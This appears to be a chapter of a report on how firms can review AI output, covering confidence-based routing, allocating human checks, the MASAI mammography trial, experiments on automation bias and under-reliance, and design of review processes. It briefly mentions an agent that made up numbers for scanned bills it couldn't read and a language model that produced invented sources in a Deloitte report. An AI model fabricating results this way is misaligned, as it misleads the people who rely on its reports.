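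A firm can let cases through unreviewed when the AI is confident only if nothing requires a person to decide them. An AI that rejects only the job applicants it is most sure about still makes a solely automated decision about each of them, so Article 22 of the GDPR applies. The firm also needs evidence that the AI is calibrated when it is confident, based on recent cases that a person answered without seeing its output. Finally, the firm must be able to tolerate the errors that will get through, which could include one misunderstanding that affects hundreds of cases at once. Automation is much easier to justify if someone can reverse the decisions later.

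The evidence goes out of date, and routing makes this hard to notice. Once the AI alone decides the cases it is confident about, the analyst learns the correct answers only for the uncertain ones. If the AI starts making confident mistakes, she can't detect them from the cases she still handles.

To audit the automated cases, the firm picks some at random and has a person answer them without seeing the AI's answers. Random selection matters because a reviewer who picks the odd-looking cases will miss the plausible errors. If the AI's confidence in its automated answers averages 97%, about 3% of its answers in the sample should be wrong. If 9% are wrong, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the firm can recalibrate the AI, automate a narrower range of cases or stop automating until it finds the cause.

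An audit limits how long a fault can continue, but it catches few individual errors. Suppose the AI decides 2,000 figures a week by itself and gets 5% wrong. A person who audits 2% of the figures will see about two of the 100 errors, and the other 98 will go into use. Auditing is therefore enough only where the firm can tolerate those 98 errors.

### Learning to defer

Cases in which the AI is equally confident can differ a lot in how hard they are for a person. The AI might have 60% confidence in both a figure from an English report, which the analyst could check in a minute, and one from a Japanese report she can't read. A rule based only on confidence would send her both.

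In learning to defer (Madras et al., 2018; Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), developers train a system to decide which cases to hand to a person. The training data contain past cases with the correct answer and the person's own decision, so the system can learn where the person tends to be right. Such a system might keep the Japanese report despite its low confidence, because the analyst would do no better. The method needs many cases that a person has already decided, and the system may need retraining when the staff or the AI changes.

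Agarwal and colleagues object that such methods usually treat a person's accuracy as fixed, although it depends on what the person knows about the case. Without any AI output, participants in the second stage were right on about 61% of the statements that GPT-4o rated less than 40% likely to be true. When the same participants were told that such statements had a 24% chance of being true, they were right on 73%, so a system that used the 61% figure would badly underestimate their accuracy with the AI's estimate.

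A firm can also split a single case between the AI and a person. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the assessment of a research paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the rigour of its evidence. An AI rated all ten, and the researchers looked for the few where a human rating would most improve a prediction of the paper's average review score. On up to 3,408 conference submissions, the AI's ratings combined with human ratings of three aspects predicted the score about as well as human ratings of all ten.

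The rule favours having people rate the aspects on which human ratings vary in ways that the AI's ratings don't predict, provided this variation affects the final score. A large gap between human and AI ratings is not enough, because a consistent gap is easy to correct. If the AI rates every paper's clarity two points too high, subtracting two points fixes the error. But if it gives nearly every paper the same rating for rigour while human ratings differ widely, a person has to rate rigour. Choosing the aspects on which people and the AI disagreed most gave substantially worse predictions.

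Tan and colleagues had a language model extract the "human" ratings from existing reviews, so nobody in this study reviewed just three aspects of a paper. They acknowledge that this probably makes the predictions look better than they would be in practice. The rule also chose the same three aspects for every paper, so in this case a fixed division of labour would have worked as well as deciding paper by paper.

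### Spending a limited number of checks

Routing work by confidence depends on having measured how reliable the AI is. A firm that has just started using AI on many tasks often hasn't measured this, and its staff have limited time for checks.

In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) study how to divide those checks among tasks when the goal is an accurate average for each task. In one task, the analyst might estimate the average emissions of companies in one industry. The AI produces a figure for every company, a person checks a random sample, and the average difference between the AI's figures and the checked ones is used to correct the AI's average. If the AI's figures for retailers are 3,000 tonnes too low on average in the sample, she adds 3,000 tonnes to its average for all retailers.

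A few checks are enough to correct an error that is the same size everywhere. Errors that vary unpredictably need many more. Ye and colleagues measure this difficulty by *A*, the variance in the human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. With *n* checks, the variance of the corrected average is about *A*/*n*. If *w* is the importance of a task and *c* the cost of one check, the best number of checks is proportional to:

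√(*w* × *A* / *c*)

Suppose *A* is 4 for utilities and 1 for retailers, with equal importance and cost. Utilities should then get twice as many checks as retailers, because the square root of 4 is 2. Out of 300 checks, utilities would get 200 and retailers 100.

Nobody knows *A* in advance, so Ye and colleagues begin with three checks per task and estimate *A* from them. They give each further check to the task where they expect the largest improvement for its cost, and they update the estimate after every result. They also add a margin to the estimated *A* of tasks with few checks. Without this margin, a hard task that happened to look easy in its first three checks might get too few further checks.

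In simulations, this method needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers than an equal split to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey, in which GPT-4.1-mini predicted how people would answer 68 questions, it needed at most 4.5% fewer, even though *A* was about ten times as large for the hardest question as for the easiest. An equal split is therefore a reasonable start for a small project. Unequal checking helps more when tasks also differ in importance and cost. In constructed scenarios where tasks differed in *A*, importance and cost, it reduced the error by up to 40%.

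The survey also shows that a disagreement between a person and an AI isn't always the AI's error. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, respondents' agreement with their own earlier answers averaged 0.82, and their agreement with the AI's predictions averaged 0.76.

The method improves averages and isn't designed to find individual errors. To keep wrong figures out of use, the analyst can rank checks by the loss they prevent per minute. This is the probability that an item is wrong (*p*), times the probability that the check catches the error (*d*), times the loss if the error escapes (*L*), divided by the minutes the check takes. Suppose each escaped error costs $5,000. If 2% of copied figures are wrong and a one-minute check catches 90% of those errors, each minute of checking prevents an average loss of $90. If 15% of blank cells are wrong and a ten-minute search finds 80% of the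 missing figures, each minute prevents only $60. She should therefore check the copied figures first, although they are wrong much less often. She still needs a few random checks of every kind of item, because the ranking depends on the accuracy of her estimates of *p*.

### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial was a large field test of routing in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray) in Sweden, although Lund University says breast radiologists are in short supply. The trial tested whether an AI could identify which mammograms need only one reader.

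*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

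| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same with and without AI.

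Interval cancers are a better measure of whether screening is missing fewer cancers than detection counts are, because some of the additional cancers detected might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are those that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled screening. With the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, out of roughly 53,000 each.

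The trial tested whether the interval cancer rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it. The result met that limit, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. But that range includes zero difference, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, did rise significantly. Most of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening (1.4 per 1,000) and only a little from the drop in interval cancers (0.2 per 1,000). If many of the extra cancers were harmless, the higher sensitivity would overstate the benefit. The expert panel thinks this is unlikely because most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

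MASAI routed work much more cautiously than the fact-checking experiment did. A low score removed only the second reading, so at least one radiologist still read every examination. In the retrospective comparison of software versions, the older version of an AI model gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. A clinic that let the AI clear every lower-scoring examination by itself would have missed the other cancers, about one in eight.

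The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers of the same kind. A cut-off of 10 therefore selects a different group of patients after an update, and a clinic has to check again whether one reader is enough for patients who score below it. For interval cancers, the share with the top score barely changed (45.0% and 44.5%), so more than half would have fallen below the cut-off with either version.

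The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from routing. The radiologists in the AI group also saw the program's marks, which may have helped them find cancers. Most of the time savings presumably came from dropping the second reading.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different arrangement from the one in an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. Any examination the AI scored above a set limit went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had selected it. This did better than the conventional procedure, but two people still had to read every examination.

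## Why reviewers miss errors and reject correct work

The worked example used invented figures for the reviewer, who caught 70% of the AI's errors and rejected 5% of its correct profiles. Reviewers in experiments have often done worse. Some accept wrong results that they could have checked in a minute, which lowers the detection rate (*d*). Some discard correct results from an AI that is more accurate than they are, which raises the false rejection rate (*f*).

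### Following wrong output and missing what the system doesn't flag

Researchers divide the errors that automation bias causes into two kinds. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong output, as when the AI enters last year's figure for a steel maker and the analyst accepts it. An error of omission happens when a person overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning. For example, if the AI marks 30 of 200 figures as uncertain and the analyst checks only those 30, she misses any wrong figure among the other 170.

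*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka describes the experiment in more detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Over eight short flights, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

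Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid didn't announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
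| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid almost never missed the six unannounced events, so the events weren't hard to notice. Among students with the aid, only one followed none of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all of them.

The aid still made the students more accurate overall, because they got 83 of the 88 ordinary events right with it and 72 without it. But it also led to errors that people working alone hardly ever made. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious those new errors are.

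Professional pilots made the same kind of error in a more realistic simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all of them shut down an engine when the computer falsely reported a fire, although they had been reminded of five other indicators they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the computer's message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. A firm therefore can't learn how its reviewers behave by asking them how they would handle a suspicious result.

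### Why people overlook errors

Checking less is partly sensible. If 95% of an AI's figures are right, a reviewer who checks every figure finds nothing wrong 19 times out of 20, and she could have spent that time on something else. But if she stops checking, she misses the one figure in 20 that is wrong. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites earlier work by Lyell and Coiera, who concluded that a more accurate system can make people more likely to overlook its errors because they stop evaluating its output critically.

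People also try less hard when they share responsibility. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt they could off-load responsibility onto the aid made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but in a later experiment in the same report, a second crew member reduced neither kind of error.

Seeing an AI's answer can change what people look for. If the AI gives a company's Scope 1 emissions as 12,400 tonnes, the analyst may search the table for 12,400, find it in the previous year's column, and move on. Psychologists call this pull towards a first number or answer "anchoring". Romeo and Conti report that in a study by Agudo and colleagues (2024), participants who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cao and colleagues (2023) found that giving people less time for the final decision increased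 the AI's influence, while giving them longer to study the case before seeing its suggestion encouraged them to trust their own judgement.

Rare errors are harder to find, even for people who are trying. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures for a particular kind of object. The searchers missed about 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. Reading an emissions table is a different task from scanning a picture, so the size of the effect may differ.

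When errors are rare, a larger share of the reviewer's objections are also mistaken. The reviewer in the first section checked 1,000 figures and rejected 40 wrong ones and 19 correct ones, so most of her objections were right. If a better AI got only 5 figures wrong and she worked as before, she would reject 4 wrong figures and about 20 correct ones. After several colleagues tell her that a figure she rejected was fine, she may well start objecting less.

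Workload makes all of this worse. The earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise found that people trust a system's output too much when it is complicated to verify, and that mental overload is the main obstacle to proper checking. The recruiter with 72 seconds per application has little choice but to go along with the AI for most applications.

Polished output may remove some of the usual signs of error. A colleague who is unsure about a merger might leave a question mark in the margin, while a language model can describe the merger wrongly in the same confident prose it uses for everything else. The evidence on presentation is less direct than that on anchoring. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists saw heatmaps of the areas behind an AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis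 when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. In a personnel selection study by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), dashboards that heavily condensed the data made people check less, although their decisions didn't get worse.

### An experiment with emissions figures

Some errors get through because the reviewer doesn't know enough to recognise them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026) tested this on almost exactly the analyst's task. In the study, 2,784 crowd workers in the US checked emissions figures against tables from real company reports.

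Each screen showed a table, a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the rules for which figures count. Participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control the errors, which they modelled on mistakes that language models had made with such tables. Each participant checked ten figures, but the results cover only the last seven, of which four were wrong and three were correct.

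The experiment varied three things at random:

- whether participants who marked a figure as incorrect also had to type the correct one
- whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong
- whether participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, by being among the most accurate 10%.

Having to type the correct figure made people object less, so they caught fewer wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, but didn't differ in a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra step could still cost a firm a lot of money, because a missed error is usually more expensive than a needless second look.

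The other two changes had no clear effect. Participants who first saw three wrong figures were about as accurate afterwards as those who first saw three correct ones. By contrast, Nourani and colleagues (2022) found, according to Romeo and Conti, that people relied on a system more and made more errors when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Three examples may be too few to form an impression, or people may have judged each table afresh. The bonus didn't help either, perhaps because it was small or because people were already doing their best.

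The kind of error mattered far more than any of these changes.

| What was wrong with the figure | Share of checks that caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip in the number itself, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or the wrong scope | About 77% |
| A number that didn't meet the rules for what counts | 31% |

Anyone who compares the figure with the table can see the first two kinds of error. Participants had to understand the rules, which were at the bottom of every screen, to catch the third. They spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds on average) as on correct ones (55 seconds), so there is no sign that they gave the wrong ones more thought.

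Lack of knowledge also led people to reject correct work. To recognise that one figure from a BlackBerry report was correct, participants had to know the difference between market-based and location-based Scope 2 emissions. Only 21% accepted it. A colleague who had never heard of the two methods might approve wrong Scope 2 figures in the analyst's spreadsheet and reject correct ones, however carefully he read the reports.

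Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. The half with less favourable attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the half with more favourable attitudes.

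But the task favoured sceptics because four of the seven figures were wrong. Someone who rejected everything without reading it would have scored 57%, not far below the average. If 95% of the figures had been correct, the sceptics' extra rejections would have counted against them much more, and they might have been the less accurate group. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, and the experiment had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions.

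### Experts follow wrong output too

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists. Twenty-seven of them assessed mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image is, and saw a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. Romeo and Conti give these results:

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong |
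|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the cases wrong. Experience mainly helped them resist suggestions that were too alarming; when the AI missed something, the groups were about equally likely to go along with it. The figures don't include readings without suggestions, so they can't show how many of these cases the radiologists would have got wrong on their own.

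Teachers have the same difficulty with marks. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. The teachers could work out the fair mark from a list showing which of the exercise's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested mark was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggested mark was too lenient. The researchers also chose at random whether to attribute the suggested mark to a colleague or an AI.

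When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Their own marks were an average of 1.58 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.38 when they thought a colleague had given it. In the paper's regression, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.38-point average. When the mark was too lenient, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought it came from an AI or a colleague.

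Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is broader than the results support, because the effect appeared only for harsh marks. The harsh mark was three points too low. Even with the list of correct answers in front of them, teachers gave final marks that were still about half that distance from the fair mark, no matter who had supposedly given the harsh one. Anchoring on any finished mark seems to have been the larger problem, and the AI label added to it.

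Each teacher judged only one exercise, and their marks had no consequences. Every suggestion was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether teachers would have accepted a correct mark from an AI.

### Whether people simply trust AI too much

Excessive trust explains only part of this. The students in Skitka's experiment underestimated the aid's reliability, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they followed two-thirds of its wrong instructions. The Greek teachers rated the AI less favourably than the colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness, but they still let more of its harsh marks stand. Teachers who thought more highly of the AI's ability did defer to it more.

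Romeo and Conti reached a similar conclusion from their 35 studies, which were published between 2015 and April 2025 and had 19,774 participants in total. Trust was one of the most consistent influences on reliance, but it didn't explain automation bias by itself. In a dermatology study by Küper and colleagues (2025), trust explained at most 24.1% of the variation in how much people relied on the AI. In a study by Gaube and colleagues (2021), radiologists rated AI advice as lower in quality than human advice but still relied on it.

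Romeo and Conti searched for studies of automation bias and over-reliance, so their review probably under-represents people who ignore good advice. Some of the studies measured reliance by counting agreement with wrong suggestions, and others by counting how often people changed their answer to match the AI's, which can be the right thing to do.

People may trust an AI partly because they have relied on it. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who accepted more of an AI's biased advice also found the advice more helpful (*r* = 0.43). They may have followed it because they found it helpful, or found it helpful because they never noticed what was wrong with it. Either way, a reviewer who says the AI is doing well may have missed its errors.

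Telling reviewers to trust the AI less is unlikely to stop them from missing errors. A reviewer who trusts it less doesn't gain more time or learn the difference between two accounting methods, and she may start rejecting correct work.

### Rejecting or discounting correct work

Under-reliance gets less attention than automation bias, perhaps because it rarely causes a scandal. If a reviewer rejects a correct profile and someone spends four hours redoing it, the fund still gets a correct profile and nobody notices the wasted time.

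In the worked example, raising *f* from 5% to 20% adds about $51 to the expected labour cost of each profile. It also adds about five wrong profiles per 1,000, because people make errors in some of the correct profiles they redo. AI-executed work with review would then be cheaper than AI assistance only for losses up to about $4,400, instead of $7,900.

Professionals who use language models seem to both accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. In an experiment by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians gave up a correct answer in 35% of the cases where only they had been right, and failed to adopt one in 36% of the cases where only the AI had been right. Under-reliance still caused more errors, because cases where only the AI had been right were much more common.

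In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose chest X-rays and varied whether they saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI, an image classifier, gave the probability of each possible condition. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

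Seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve average accuracy, even though the radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who were confident. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did make the radiologists more accurate.

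Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explain these results. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own ("automation neglect"). They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

The first mistake can be written in terms of odds, the probability that a patient has a condition divided by the probability that she doesn't. If the two sources of evidence are independent and the condition is as likely as not beforehand, a simplified version of the model is:

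combined odds = own odds × (AI's odds)^*b*

With *b* = 1, the radiologist gives the AI's evidence its full weight. A lower *b* means she gives it too little weight, and a higher *b* too much. Suppose she estimates the probability of pneumonia at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and the AI's estimate is 95% (odds of 19 to 1). With full weight, the combined odds are 19 to 4, or a probability of 83%. If *b* is 0.5, the probability is only about 52%, and she may well decide against treatment.

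The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the radiologist and the AI each put the probability at 80% because of the same shadow. The AI has only confirmed that there is a shadow, so the combined probability should stay close to 80%. It would be 94% if their evidence were independent.

Agarwal and colleagues show that someone who only gives the AI too little weight still does better with it than without it, but double counting can make a person less accurate than she would have been alone. Telling radiologists to rely more on the AI could make this loss of accuracy worse in some cases. The fact-checkers in the previous section also gave confident predictions too little weight, so that mistake isn't limited to medicine.

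The study used an older image classifier, and the radiologists read past cases. Specialists' combined opinion also doesn't prove what a patient had. But the radiologists used an interface much like their usual one, which makes the results more relevant to practice than those of most experiments with crowd workers.

### When to expect each failure

A reviewer's existing beliefs affect which mistake she makes. In a study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), described in Romeo and Conti's review, participants followed an algorithm's advice selectively when deciding whether to end teachers' contracts. They were more inclined to act on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. Two other studies in the review also found no general automation bias and described confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, as more important.

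The emissions analyst will therefore probably accept a wrong figure if it is close to last year's. She may also reject a figure that the AI copied correctly if it differs sharply from last year's, for example because a steel maker halved its emissions by selling a plant.

The order of work also matters. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) compared showing physicians an AI's diagnostic advice before and after they made their own assessment. When they saw the advice first, physicians were more accurate overall but more easily misled by wrong advice. After making their own assessment first, some stuck to it when the AI disagreed, which can preserve a wrong diagnosis as well as a correct one.

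Expertise can make reviewers better or worse at judging AI advice. Kücking and colleagues (2024) found that among 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds, those with better diagnostic skills and specific training were less likely to accept false AI advice. But Romeo and Conti note that experts are also more likely to stick to a first judgement and dismiss good advice. Experts can also trust AI too much. Keding and Meissner (2021) studied 150 senior executives making research investment decisions and found that they overestimated the AI's reliability because it seemed objective.

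People who know a little about AI may be more likely to rely on it too much than those who know nothing. In a study of national security decisions, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people with minimal knowledge of AI tended to avoid it, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with extensive knowledge were the most balanced. An office worker who has taken a short course and used a chatbot for a year probably belongs in the middle group.

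A visible mistake can also make people trust an algorithm too little. Beck and colleagues cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), who found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms humans overall. A fund might see both failures within a month. After 500 correct figures, reviewers stop opening the reports and an error reaches the risk model. Then they start rejecting correct figures because nobody wants to be responsible for the next error.

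Reviewers are more likely to miss errors than to reject correct work when the AI is usually right, its result looks complete, checking is slow and objecting takes extra work. Needless rejections become more likely when the AI's work has recently embarrassed someone, or when its answer contradicts an experienced reviewer's first impression. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge a result will make both mistakes, as the participants in the emissions experiment did.

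### Invented sources in a government report

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report that the consulting firm Deloitte had written under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report examined the rules and computer system that the department uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the sources didn't exist. One was a book supposedly written by a law professor he knew of, with a title well outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

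Deloitte issued a corrected version in October and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. Deloitte disclosed in the new version that it had used a language model to help prepare the report, but it didn't say that the model had caused the errors. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

It isn't clear how closely anyone at Deloitte or the department checked the references. A false reference has an author, a title and a year like any other, so a reader who only skims the list sees nothing unusual. Rudge was suspicious of the book because he knew the professor's work. A reviewer without that knowledge could have found the same error by searching for the title in a library catalogue.

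## Setting up a review that finds errors

Few reviewers look up every reference in a report unless someone has planned for it and left time for it. A firm can plan a review in seven steps:

1. Write down what an acceptable result looks like before the AI starts.
2. Require output that a person can check in parts.
3. Run automatic checks before a person looks at the result.
4. Choose a reviewer who could have done the task, and limit how much she reviews.
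5. Decide whether she forms her own view before she sees the AI's answer.
6. Make rejecting a result no more work than accepting it.
7. Give her the time and authority to refuse.

Experiments have tested steps 5 and 6 and parts of step 2 most directly. The other steps are based more on the reasons reviewers miss errors.

### Write the acceptance criteria first

An acceptance criterion is a condition that a result must meet before anyone uses it. For the emissions spreadsheet, the analyst might require every Scope 2 figure to be market-based, cover 2025, be in tonnes and have a page number. "Accurate and complete" wouldn't work, because two reviewers could disagree about whether a spreadsheet meets it. She should also write down which errors don't matter, so that nobody rejects a figure over a rounding difference of one tonne.

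If a reviewer waits until she has the result to set her criteria, the AI's choices may influence them. For example, a profile that leaves out suppliers' emissions can look complete to a reviewer who didn't decide beforehand whether to include them.

The emissions experiment showed that having the rules in view isn't enough. It probably helps to turn each rule into a question that the reviewer answers for each figure, such as which year, scope or method it uses. Doctors use checklists similarly, and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that such aids, used at the moment of decision, improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common mistakes in reasoning.

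Written criteria will still be incomplete. As Krentsel and colleagues point out, people can often judge a concrete result more easily than state the rule behind their judgement. In one of their examples, a firm doesn't realise that refunds need human approval until an AI agent has processed its first four-figure refund. The reviewer therefore needs permission to reject a result for a reason that isn't on the list. The analyst can then add that reason before the next batch.

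### Ask for output that a person can check in parts

A reviewer can check a figure quickly if she sees the relevant row of the company's table next to it. She needs the intermediate results to check a calculation, and the source passage for each claim to check a written report. She also needs a record of the work, including which files the AI opened and which it couldn't read. Otherwise, she might not notice that the AI had made up numbers for files it couldn't read, as an agent did with scanned bills in the freelancer study. A log that the software writes automatically is better evidence than the AI's own account, which can also be wrong.

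In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowd workers eight claims each. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's stated certainty and two documents it had drawn on. The participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty.

Participants overwhelmingly said the documents were the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but they used the documents less often when they also had a written explanation. Links alone may help even less, since Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The analyst should therefore ask for the supporting passage beside each claim, so that checking takes no extra clicks.

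Even when the output is divided into parts, someone still has to judge the whole, including whether the selection of sources is one-sided. Smaller pieces also don't automatically make people more critical. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found in an experiment that people overrode wrong AI advice less often when it came in separate parts than when it came as one combined recommendation.

### Don't count an explanation as a check

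*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people make better decisions when an AI explains its answers. The study had 1,626 participants and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation: highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the logic questions.

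Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% without explanations and 88% with the most common kind. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so on the beer reviews and logic questions, accuracy rose where the AI was right and fell where it was wrong.

The book reviews were an exception: explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on this task and learned to rely on the AI less. The team also gave people arguments for the two most likely answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with uncertain recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

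In the newer experiment on separate and combined advice, explanations helped slightly. They raised the share of decisions in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and 3.8 points with separate advice. But people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The benefit must therefore have come from people following correct advice more often, which doesn't help them find errors.

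Some explanations do help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. An explanation is probably most useful if it points to something the reviewer can look up. A reviewer can confirm or refute "This is the market-based row on page 61" in seconds, whereas "This figure best reflects the company's emissions" sounds reassuring but gives them nothing specific to look up.

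### Run automatic checks first

Software can confirm that a page number exists, that the figure appears on that page and that the parts add up to the total. It can also flag figures that differ from last year's by a factor of 1,000, which usually means the AI got the unit wrong. The AI can correct these faults before a person spends time on them.

Automatic checks also change which errors the reviewer has to find. Suppose 50 of 1,000 figures are wrong, 30 because of a slip in the number and 20 because they break a rule about what counts. At the detection rates in the emissions experiment (82% for slips and 31% for broken rules), a reviewer working without software would catch about 31 of the 50. If software first removes all 30 slips, she would catch only about 6 of the remaining 20. Fewer errors would remain after her review (14 instead of 19), but her detection rate would fall from 62%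 to 31%. She should use the time the software saves her to check whether the figures follow the rules.

She also needs to know what the software checked. If all she sees is a green tick, she may assume the figure is right, when the software only found the number somewhere on the page.

### Choose the reviewer and limit the volume

Someone who couldn't have done the task will struggle to judge the result. *AI Knows Best?* cites research in which non-experts relied on AI too much because they were less able to tell whether it was right. An expert costs more per hour and can still be misled by wrong suggestions, as the mammogram study showed, but there is little alternative when finding the errors requires knowledge of the subject.

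If the stakes justify a second reviewer, the firm can choose someone likely to disagree. An AI trained on the judgements of many experts gives a single answer, which hides the differences between them. *Doubting AI Predictions* (De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, 2022) proposes a method that identifies experts who would probably disagree with the AI on a given case and recommends one for a second opinion. The fund could do something similar informally, for example by having an engineer look at a profile that an accountant has already approved. The two should work separately, because people may check less when they share responsibility.

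The firm can work out how much AI output its reviewers can check by timing a few careful reviews. If a careful review of a job application takes ten minutes, a recruiter can review at most 48 in an eight-hour day, so 400 applications need more than eight working days. If the AI produces results faster than people can review them, the firm has to slow it down, add reviewers or give it a different task.

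### Decide when the reviewer sees the AI's answer

Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the questions, always because it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one.

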